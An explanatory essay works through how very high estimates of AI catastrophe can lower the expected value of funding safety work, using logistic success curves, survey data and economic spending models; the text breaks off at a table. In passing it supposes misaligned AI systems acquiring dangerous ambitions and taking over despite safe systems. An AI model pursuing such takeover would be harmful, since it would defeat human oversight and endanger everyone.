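# Why very high AI catastrophe estimates can lower the expected value of funding safety work

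## What does a funder have to estimate to value a safety grant?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field concerns the worst case, in which AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A person's probability for that outcome is called their p(doom). A higher p(doom) does not necessarily make a safety grant more valuable, although donors often assume it does. A donor who puts p(doom) at 25% for this century and thinks the problem is solvable could have a stronger reason to give than one who puts it at 95%, because the second donor may think grantees can do almost nothing to change the outcome and may expect some other danger to destroy humanity even if AI does not. Here, a moderate estimate is a p(doom) of roughly 10% to 50%, and a very high estimate is one of 90% or more.

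### The formula

Let s be the probability that humanity avoids the catastrophe, so that p(doom) is 1 − s. A grant changes s by some amount, Δs. Let V be the value of surviving, meaning how much better things go if the catastrophe does not happen than if it does. Then:

value of the grant = Δs × V

The funder compares the result with what the same money would do elsewhere.

Suppose a $1 million grant raises the probability of survival by one in a million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the best alternative, perhaps a health charity, saves a life for every $5,000, the same money would save 200 lives there, so the safety grant is 40 times better. The safety grant would break even if it raised the probability of survival by one in 40 million. This calculation does not use the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe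 without the grant. Raising the probability of survival from 90% to 90.0001% saves as many lives in expectation as raising it from 5% to 5.0001%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons the same way about a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if they can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure doesn't depend on the baseline risk, provided the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a relative reduction of 0.1% in a 30% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be only about 2.5 million.

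V can vary too. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from a research group that studies the long-term future, approximates the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the chance that a surviving civilisation flourishes. An extra percentage point of survival probability is then worth four times as much to someone who puts the chance of flourishing at 40% as to someone who puts it at 10%.

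### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few funders can estimate Δs directly. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks the good that an extra person or dollar does into three factors. Importance, which it calls scale, is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the remaining problem that a given percentage increase in total effort would solve; 80,000 Hours uses a doubling. Neglectedness reflects how little effort the problem already receives, and so how large a percentage increase an extra dollar buys.

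At first sight p(doom) does enter this version, because a bigger risk is a more important problem. Forethought shows that it cancels. The remaining problem is 1 − s, so solving all of it is worth (1 − s) × V. Tractability has the same 1 − s underneath, since it measures progress as a fraction of what remains. With E for total effort and ΔE for the extra effort:

(1 − s)V × [Δs ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [ΔE ÷ E] × [1 ÷ E] = (Δs ÷ ΔE) × V

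The multiplication leaves the marginal effect, Δs ÷ ΔE, times the value of surviving. Forethought calls the marginal effect "movability". The $1 million grant above, which adds one in a million to s, removes 2.5 millionths of the remaining problem if the baseline risk is 40%, and 1.25 millionths if it is 80%. Doubling the risk doubles importance but halves tractability, so the grant's value stays the same.

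A funder who raises p(doom) from 40% to 80% without changing tractability doubles their estimate of Δs. That is a claim about how well the grantee's work will go in a more dangerous world, and the new risk estimate alone doesn't support it. The funder also can't infer the marginal effect from tractability alone. Forethought points out that raising a probability of success from 98% to 99% and raising it from 80% to 90% both close half of the remaining gap, but the second gain is ten times as large.

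### Baseline risk and the difference made

People debating AI often confuse these quantities. Sceptics call safety work a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical benefit in return for someone's wallet. The victim multiplies the minute chance that the stranger is honest by the enormous payoff, and hands the wallet over. Defenders answer that safety work cannot be a mugging, because p(doom) is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that both sides are wrong.

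He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the toss will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, since the probability of hell is 50%. That reply wouldn't persuade anyone to pay, because the 50% is the baseline risk. Giving him the wallet lowers that risk by at most one in a bajillion (strictly half of that, because the coin might have landed heads anyway).

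Taken literally, the formula above implies handing over the wallet, because half of one in a bajillion, times ten bajillion people, is an expected five people kept out of hell. Someone who still refuses is rejecting the use of expected value at very small probabilities, which is a respectable position and a separate dispute. Either way, the number to argue about is the probability of making a difference.

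Thornley thinks this probability is high enough for AI, because the outcome is still open and you are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is rather thin. Being connected to powerful people through a chain of acquaintances is very different from having influence over them, and his only estimate is that the chance is far above one in a bajillion.

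Readers discussing the post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, offered better reasons. One observed that people who cite a high p(doom) are mostly debating what governments should do, and assume that society could cut the risk if it tried. That assumption seems safe for the world as a whole or for the US government. The assumption that a single person could cut the risk is much too doubtful to leave unstated, and a grantmaker falls somewhere between. Another reader argued that the worry about Pascal's mugging fails wherever many small actions add up to a large change. This applies well to a funder. A hundred grants that each add one in 100,000 to the probability of survival together add one in a thousand, so it would be odd to reject every one of them for being small. Aviation works on the same principle. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that engine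 failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet most people admire the pilots who train for it.

In a further reply to Thornley, a reader argued that a safety project can backfire, whereas the stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing. According to this reader, most people in the field believe that some respected interventions raise the risk, but they disagree about which ones. Δs is therefore the chance that the grant averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. If a project has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, the net gain is one in a million. But the funder could easily have underestimated the chance of causing one by half, and if it is really four in a million, the grant raises the risk on balance.

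### Odds and log-odds

Small changes near 0% or 100% are hard to compare by subtraction, so writers on the subject often use odds instead. If s is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are s divided by 1 − s, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3, or three to one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, a 50% chance of survival has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance 2.2 and a 10% chance −2.2. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes this as stretching out the probabilities near zero and one.

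Raising s from 50% to 51% has the same value under the formula as raising it from 1% to 2%, since each adds one percentage point. But the first gain moves the log-odds by 0.04 and the second moves them by 0.70, more than seventeen times as far, because the odds of survival slightly more than double. Log-odds may be the better guide to how much work each gain takes, and the logistic model that Forethought uses is based on this assumption.

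### What people in the field believe

Very high estimates are uncommon even among people who work on these risks. In February 2026, Ollie Rodriguez surveyed attendees before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers the 59 who let him publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%, almost the same range as a moderate estimate. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or above, so at most nine answered 90% or above.

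The question does not mention AI, so it covers more than p(doom). One respondent thought extinction was fairly hard to bring about, giving the example of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others said permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if human values still shaped the future. Both points suggest that the same people would give somewhat lower figures for a strictly defined AI catastrophe.

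Who attended matters more. According to the survey's own summary, the sample leans towards people who have already concluded that these risks deserve special attention. One critic went further in the comments, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, and then polled them. He guessed that the group represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Rodriguez accepted the point about shared views but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees probably answered before reading them. Another commenter named several camps outside that group, including the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose best-known members think that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI. If few people from that circle took part, the survey understates how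 common very high estimates are among the most worried, though it surely overstates how worried AI researchers are in general.

Other groups give very different numbers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question about AI, with no end date. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) contrasts those figures with the mean of 50.5% among the audience of a Harvard University event, measured before the event. Individual researchers differ as widely, and they are often estimating different things. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three examples. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% and names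 no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His unconditional estimate could be far lower if he expects governments to act.

The summit survey also asked where more resources should go, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and these answers are closer to what a funder needs. Demand was clearest for work on takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more of this work, and the mean was +0.78. Work on making the future better, beyond surviving, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14. Nearly all of that negative lean came from respondents who expect human-level AI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more resources. When respondents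 could name up to three sub-fields for significant extra investment, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%.

These scores need caution because, as one commenter suspected, some attendees may have pictured a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others pictured a fixed one and felt obliged to mark something down. Even so, people can evidently consider a danger grave and still doubt that the next dollar is best spent on it. Attendees who wrote memos for the summit also broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money. If they are right, an extra dollar buys a smaller Δs than the size of the risk might suggest, unless it is spent on recruiting or training the missing people.

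A very high p(doom) could lower the value of a grant in two ways. It could shrink Δs, because work that would change an uncertain outcome may barely affect one that is nearly settled. It could also come with a low V if the person who holds it expects high background risk, meaning all the danger that would remain even if AI turned out to be safe. Surviving AI would then be worth less, because something else would probably cut the future short.

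## Why would near-certain catastrophe mean that extra work changes little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case in MIRI's 2017 dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A character, Amber, has a stake in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. She worries that someone will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, who runs the company, does not share her worry, and his staff plan to think about security once they have a working prototype and a small market. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips. She says that raising the chance that the drones are secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good for the people who need them.

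Coral answers that extra work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that tactful advice could make him five times as likely to succeed. The odds against him would then be 200,000 to 1, and his chance would still round to 0.0%. At some point, she says, people have to give up on what they can't save. If a project had a 15% chance, however, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

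Multiplying the odds by five would raise the 15% project's chance to 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. It would raise Topaz's chance by only 0.0004 of a point, about 1/80,000 as much. To get the ten points Amber wants, Coral would have to multiply Topaz's odds by about 111,000, which takes just over seven fivefold improvements. Setbacks also change little. A competitor might make Topaz rush and cut his chance to a tenth of what it was, but Coral remarks that this too would leave it at 0.0% when rounded to one decimal place.

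The logistic success curve is an S-shaped plot of the chance of success against the work put in. It is almost flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and almost flat again at the top. In a post dated 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky placed humanity's chance of surviving AI in the "basement of the logistic success curve", where doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to that post, concludes that most of it was serious and not an April Fools' joke, since he had said much the same on other days. Some people in the field conclude that anyone who shares his estimate should leave AI safety for work that can still do some good. Yudkowsky proposed that people keep going and aim to raise the log-odds of survival, but a funder who values grants at Δs × V counts the gain in percentage points, which stays tiny at the bottom of the curve.

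### Why success might follow this curve

Coral says only that success often works this way. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, one reader suggested a reason that applies to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Suppose alignment research has to reach a certain quality for humanity to survive. Nobody can tell in advance how good the research will be, so its possible quality forms a bell curve around some average, and extra research raises that average. If the curve is a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails, each unit of research adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the threshold lies.

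For example, suppose quality is measured in points, the bell curve has a scale of 10 points, and one more research team raises the average by 5 points. The log-odds of success equal the average minus the threshold, divided by the scale, so the team always adds 0.5. If the average was at the threshold, the chance of success rises from 50% to 62%. If the average was 40 points short, the chance rises from 1.8% to 2.9%, and if it was 80 points short, from 0.03% to 0.06%. The team does equally good work in all three cases, but its work decides the outcome only if the research would otherwise have fallen just short, which is unlikely when the average is far below the threshold.

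Commenting on the same post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposed that his own p(doom) was 20% and Yudkowsky's 99%, without naming a period. He then imagined researchers finding a practical way to understand what an AI system knows about the world. An outstanding success of that kind might lower his estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Christiano's estimate of the risk would fall by half and Yudkowsky's by only about a hundredth, but the odds of survival would rise by similar factors, 2.25 for Christiano and 2.02 for Yudkowsky. The two could therefore agree on how much the breakthrough helps, and their disagreement would be over how likely humanity is to fail anyway.

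An analogy from the same discussion uses a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning the first digit makes a random guess ten times as likely to open it. With three dials, the chance rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With ten dials, it rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion, which is also a tenfold improvement but almost no use to someone who gets a single guess.

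### The marginal effect

Forethought states the idea as a formula. Let B be the log-odds of survival without the grant, ΔE the extra effort that the grant pays for, and α the distance that one unit of effort moves the log-odds. Then:

ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] = B + α × ΔE

A small rise of Δs in the probability of survival raises the left side by Δs ÷ [s(1 − s)], because the slope of the log-odds is 1 ÷ s + 1 ÷ (1 − s), which equals 1 ÷ [s(1 − s)]. The right side rises by α × ΔE. Setting the two equal gives the marginal effect:

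Δs ÷ ΔE = α × s(1 − s)

The last part is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of catastrophe. It peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even and falls to 0.09 when either chance is 10%, and to about 0.01 when either is 1%. When catastrophe is almost certain, 1 − s is almost 1, so the marginal effect is roughly α × s. A funder who halves their estimate of the chance of survival, from 1% to 0.5%, should then halve the value they put on every grant.

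The formula applies to small changes. For a programme large enough to double the odds of survival, calculating directly from the odds gives the exact answer. In the table, p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe this century if nobody funds the programme.

| p(doom) before | Odds of survival, before and after | p(doom) after | Gain in survival, percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
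|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 → 38 | 2.6% | 2.4 | 49% |
| 20% | 4 → 8 | 11.1% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 50% | 1 → 2 | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 90% | 1/9 → 2/9 | 81.8% | 8.2 | 9% |
| 99% | 1/99 → 2/99 | 98.0% | 0.98 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1/999 → 2/999 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Doubling the odds of avoiding catastrophe adds about as much to the chance of survival when p(doom) is 90% as when it is 20%, and nearly twice as much as when it is 10%, where the gain is 4.7 percentage points. The gain is largest when p(doom) starts at about 59%. For a very small grant, the best starting point is 50%, but a large grant moves the probability across the steep part of the curve, so it adds most when the chance of survival starts a little below 50%. Between a p(doom) of 90% and 99.9%, the gain falls by a factor of about 80. The gain is also small when p(doom) is very low, at only half a point for a p(doom) of 1%.

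So the argument applies to fewer people than it might seem. The most pessimistic respondent to the summit survey of safety leaders answered 95%, and at that figure doubling the odds of survival gains 4.5 percentage points, almost twice what it gains at 5%. Someone with a p(doom) of 99.9% can use the logistic model to explain why safety work is hopeless, but someone at 90% can't.

The earlier $1 million grant raised the probability of survival by one in a million and was 40 times as good as a health charity, counting only people alive now. Suppose it has this effect when p(doom) is 50%, which makes α four millionths. With the same α, the grant is about 14 times as good as the charity at a p(doom) of 90%, 1.6 times as good at 99%, and only a sixth as good at 99.9%. The two are equally good at about 99.4%. These figures slightly understate the grant's relative value, because a child saved from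 malaria also gains less if a catastrophe is likely to follow within a few years.

### Where on the curve humanity stands

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the same curve but disagrees with Yudkowsky about where humanity is on it. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the groups working on the problem don't grow or have any surprising insights. He concludes that we "aren't stuck at the bottom" and that extra effort is worth more now than it would be at either end of the curve. The table supports him, since doubling the odds of survival adds 8.2 points when the chance starts at 10%.

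Karnofsky's case for the 10% depends on luck as much as on skill. AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to make safe, even if far stronger ones are not. Safe systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and could do alignment research, find security holes and help enforce standards. Karnofsky takes three main objections seriously. AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before anyone has a safe human-level system. Even human-level AI might be hard to build without giving it dangerous ambitions. A few dangerous systems might also be able to cause a catastrophe despite being greatly outnumbered by safe ones. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to hold.

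That is weaker support than it sounds, because three such objections can together imply a high risk. If they were independent and each had a 49% probability, the chance that none was right would be only 13%. But even 13% is well above the bottom of the curve. For that chance to fall to 1%, three independent objections would each need a probability of about 78%. Karnofsky doesn't claim to have ruled that out, and he admits that many people will find his picture vague and wishful.

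The disagreement also affects what a funder would choose to fund. Karnofsky writes that people who think only a miracle can help tend to focus on gaining time for it to happen and supporting exceptionally brilliant people who might produce it. He thinks many ordinary improvements would help too, including better security, standards for AI companies, and safety advocates who communicate well and have a good reputation with regulators.

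### Many grants together

The flat part of the curve also makes the value of each grant depend on the others. If p(doom) starts at 99.9% and the odds of survival double ten times, the chance of survival rises to just over 50%. The first doubling adds a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth adds nearly 17 points. The average gain is about five points per doubling, fifty times the gain from the first doubling alone.

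A funder who judged each of the ten separately, as if it were the first, would reject them all and miss the combined gain. In the April 2022 post, which *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes on this point, Yudkowsky agreed that enough contributions of this kind would save humanity, but he didn't expect enough of them. He wrote that, realistically, a handful of projects would each help a little, more bad news would arrive, and everyone would die.

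His answer is fair but incomplete. The baseline risk already includes whatever other people will probably do, so someone who confidently expected nine more doublings should have put p(doom) below 99.9%. The increasing returns matter most to a funder who can pay for a large share of the doublings, or whose first grant would persuade others to pay for the rest. A small donor acting alone reduces the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

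### Marginal effect and tractability

People often describe all this as an argument about low tractability. But tractability in the technical sense, which measures progress as a share of the remaining problem, follows a different pattern from the marginal effect. In the logistic model, with E for total effort:

tractability = [Δs ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [ΔE ÷ E] = α × s × E

The marginal effect of extra work is small when catastrophe is either very unlikely or nearly certain. Tractability is small only when catastrophe is nearly certain, and it grows as survival becomes more likely. At the same α and total effort, a p(doom) of 1% and a p(doom) of 99% give the same marginal effect, but tractability is 99 times higher at 1%. As the last column of the table shows, doubling the odds of survival removes about half of a 5% risk but only a hundredth of a 99% risk.

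A funder who looked only for high tractability would therefore end up paying to finish nearly solved problems. For example, Forethought compares an increase from 98% to 99% with one from 80% to 90%. Both slightly more than double the odds, so they take about the same amount of work in the logistic model, but the second gains ten times as much.

### What if α is not constant?

All these results hold α fixed, which is the weakest part of the argument. Forethought says that a very low chance of success doesn't imply a small marginal effect, because α could be high. α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. To do as much good as it would at even odds, a unit of work needs an α 2.8 times as large at a p(doom) of 90%, 25 times at 99% and 250 times at 99.9%. A 2.8-fold difference between grants must be common, but a 250-fold difference needs a good explanation.

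How much extra work achieves depends partly on the shape of the bell curve. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* reports a statistician's warning that people choose the log-odds scale mostly because it is mathematically convenient, which is no evidence that the world follows it. If the quality-threshold model uses a logistic distribution, a unit of research at a 1% chance of survival achieves 4% of what it would at even odds. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the figure is about 7%, so the conclusion hardly changes. With a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, it is 0.1%, because most of the 1% then consists of lucky outcomes that would clear the threshold by a wide margin with or without the extra work. A pessimist who hopes mostly for extreme luck should therefore expect even less from a grant than the logistic model implies.

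How the money is spent probably matters more than the shape of the curve. Coral's fivefold improvement was her guess about the effect of one cheap intervention, a friendly talk with a man who doesn't want to hear it. She says real security would take experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, at least one of them a co-founder, or else a rival company under somebody qualified. Replacing Topaz's project with one that has a 15% chance would multiply the odds of getting secure drones by about 176,000. That would cost far more than a conversation, and Coral warns that investors who just put more money into a rival would, by default, choose another Topaz to run it. Still, Topaz's one-in-a-million chance assumes his company carries on as it is, so it is a poor guide to what the right grant could do.

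The same could be true of AI. Someone might put p(doom) at 99% because they expect governments to do nothing, yet believe that an international treaty would raise the chance of survival to 80%. Paying for a campaign for the treaty then looks much better than paying for a little more research. But the logistic argument also applies to the treaty. If survival has a 1% chance overall, the treaty can't have more than a 1.25% chance, because 80% of 1.25% is already 1%. The campaign's supporters therefore have to explain why it would be easier to make such an unlikely treaty happen than to improve the odds of survival through research. They could have a good explanation if nobody has seriously tried to get a treaty, but it is much harder to believe if many capable people have tried for years and failed.

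*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) presents an older model in which the effect of extra work depends largely on how much has already been done. The model assumes that a problem stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches some amount, which nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. If the possible amounts are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, every doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. Suppose the amount lies between $1 million and $10 billion. A field that has spent $10 million has a 25% chance of having solved the problem, and another $1 million adds about one percentage point. After $1 billion, the chance is 75%, and another $1 million adds only about a hundredth of a point.

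If α were constant, the fields with 25% and 75% chances of success would gain equally from extra money, since s(1 − s) is the same for both. In this model, however, α is about 100 times larger for the field at 25%, which has spent less. A field with only a 1% chance gains even more. It has spent $1.1 million, and another $100,000 would almost double its chance. A low chance of success is therefore a reason to give in this model, because it means that very little work has been done.

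Global Priorities Project notes that this pattern does not hold if some part of the task has a large and predictable cost. For example, when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine against it, but going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people. The model also assumes that a solution exists. In the comments on the post, its author explains that if the problem might be impossible, the value of working on it has to be multiplied by the probability that it isn't. If a funder's p(doom) is 99% because they are 99% sure that nobody can make advanced AI safe, a research grant is worth a hundredth of what it would be if they were sure that somebody could.

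## When does a higher risk estimate make a grant worth more?

In the logistic model, a unit of work always multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. Under some other assumptions, a higher risk estimate makes a grant worth more. Suppose a programme of safety work removes 5% of the risk, however large the risk is. If p(doom) for this century is 20%, the programme lowers it to 19%, a gain of one percentage point. If p(doom) is 99%, the programme lowers it to 94.05%, a gain of 4.95 points. The gain is always 5% of p(doom), so a funder with a higher estimate should be willing to pay more for the programme.

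Cutting the risk by a twentieth requires a much larger improvement in the odds of survival when the risk is very high. At a risk of 20%, the odds rise by less than 7%. At 99%, the chance of survival rises from 1% to almost 6%, and the odds rise more than sixfold. At 99.9%, the programme would have to multiply the odds by about 54. That is a strong claim to make for one grant, especially when the funder considers the problem almost hopeless.

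Some work could plausibly reduce the risk by a fixed proportion. For example, a grant might fund a last line of defence that has a 5% chance of working whenever everything else has failed, no matter why, and so would avert one catastrophe in twenty. But the reason for the failure usually does matter, because someone whose p(doom) is 99% probably expects AI systems capable enough to get past every defence, including the last one.

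A grant could also reduce the risk by the same number of percentage points whatever the baseline, in which case a higher risk estimate wouldn't change the grant's value. This would happen if the quality that safety research has to reach were equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range, because equal improvements in quality would then reduce the risk equally. The assumption must fail at very low risks, since a 0.5% risk can't fall by a full percentage point.

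The table compares the three assumptions for a programme that gains one percentage point when p(doom) for this century is 20%.

| p(doom) before | Gain if it removes 5% of the risk | Gain if it adds a fixed amount | Gain if it multiplies the odds of survival by 1.066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 0.07 |

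A funder whose risk estimate rises from 5% to 50% should value the programme more under both the fixed relative reduction model and the logistic model. The two models give sharply different results only at very high estimates. At 99%, the gains differ by a factor of 76.

### Spreading the chance of success over doublings

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, proposed a way to estimate how much extra work adds. He was commenting on a spreadsheet that gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided it by the number of people in the field. Shulman objected that this gives the average contribution, while the next person to join contributes less. A field of 500 people seems to have far more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. He suggested taking the probability that research makes the difference and spreading it over successive doublings of the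 total quality-adjusted work. Each doubling might then cut the risk by a relative 5% to 10%, over some range. Owen Cotton-Barratt's model for the Global Priorities Project also spreads the chance of success over doublings.

Shulman added that if catastrophe would be likely with no safety work, there is more probability to spread over the doublings. Suppose one person thinks the risk would be 90% with no work and 10% after sixteen doublings. If the doublings contribute equally, each lowers the risk by five percentage points. For someone who thinks the risk would fall from 20% to 10% over the same sixteen doublings, each lowers it by only about 0.6 points. The case for funding is therefore strongest for someone who believes that AI is very dangerous by default and that work can make it much safer.

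If a p(doom) of 99% already allows for everyone's expected work, however, the latest doubling can't have removed 5% of the risk, because the risk without it would have been 99% ÷ 0.95, or 104%. It can have removed at most one percentage point. Someone who expects the next doubling to remove 4.95 points must therefore think it will achieve about five times as much as the last one could have. Perhaps the field is about to take up a much better line of work, but steady progress wouldn't produce such a jump. A steady 5% reduction per doubling could have held for at most two doublings at a p(doom) of 90%, and for at most thirteen at 50%, so a fixed relative reduction fits a moderate estimate much better than a very high one.

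Nobody has measured the true rate. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a university student's estimate of what one more safety researcher achieves, assumes a rate of 5% per doubling and a field of about 1,100 people. The author is less confident in the rate than in any other input, and says it almost entirely determines whether the whole field cuts the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. Readers found errors in other figures in the post, so its final dollar amounts deserve little weight.

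Doublings also explain how a neglected field can be good value despite poor odds. Suppose one field of AI risk work has spent $10 million in total and looks nearly hopeless, so that doubling its total would add only 0.2 percentage points to the probability of survival. Another has spent $10 billion, and doubling its total would add five points. An extra $1 million is about a seventh of a doubling for the small field and adds 0.0275 points. For the large field, it is about one 7,000th of a doubling and adds 0.0007 points, which makes the nearly hopeless field 38 times better value.

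Neglectedness can outweigh poor tractability in this way because it varies more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that 80,000 Hours' scales cover six orders of magnitude for neglectedness and four for tractability, and estimates that tractability varies by only two or three in practice. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update made a related case for basic alignment research, guessing that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. The lack of progress was therefore only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. This argument supports funding unusual approaches that few people have tried more than it supports adding another team to a crowded line of research.

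### How much a whole society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income should go on mitigation. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his model assumes that AI development will go ahead and that it carries a one-time risk of extinction about ten years from now. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best level of spending:

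spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Society should then spend at least 1.8 cents on mitigation for every dollar it consumes.

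A higher risk estimate makes a grant worth more only if the grant's effectiveness, meaning the fraction of the risk it removes, stays the same. Holding that fraction fixed assumes that the same money removes more percentage points from a bigger risk.

To solve the model fully, Jones needs to say how the risk responds to spending. With R for the risk if nobody spends anything, f for the fraction of it that money can remove, X for total spending and k for how fast spending works:

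remaining risk = R × [(1 − f) + f × e^(−kX)]

In Jones's main case, the risk R is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones changes one assumption at a time to see how this figure changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
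|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |

Raising the initial risk fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, makes the best budget 2.8 times as large. As money becomes more effective at reducing risk, the best budget first rises and then falls, because very effective measures require less money to get the risk down. If money could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk, or if a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable part, the best budget would be zero.

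Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the removable fraction ranged from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the budget was zero in only 13% of the runs. These calculations count only people alive today. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk before acting, because a 1% risk already justifies very large spending.

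This doesn't show that a 90% risk would justify spending more, because the best budget depends on R and f only through their product, the number of percentage points of risk that money can remove. A 50% risk of which money can remove a hundredth calls for the same budget as the main case, since money can remove half a percentage point in both. Jones draws R and f independently, so in his simulations a larger risk is no harder to remove. But people often reach a very high estimate because they have decided that little can be done, and for them f should fall as R rises.

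*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports a similarly large figure. Even at a p(doom) of about 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. Growiec and Prettner compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome, so the figure is the value of removing the whole risk. A real safety budget might remove very little of that risk.

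### What experts expect from mitigation

A large survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of how experts think effort and risk are related. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists answered questions about 24 risks from AI in three rounds. After each round they saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For the risks they knew about, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, which is a threshold far below extinction.

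The experts gave one estimate for a world where companies and governments carry on as they are, and another for a world where they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. They rated all 24 risks less severe in the second world, and the estimated probability of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had started high. The last two columns below show what two simple rules would predict.

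| Risk | As things are | With mitigation | If mitigation halved the risk | If it doubled the odds of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
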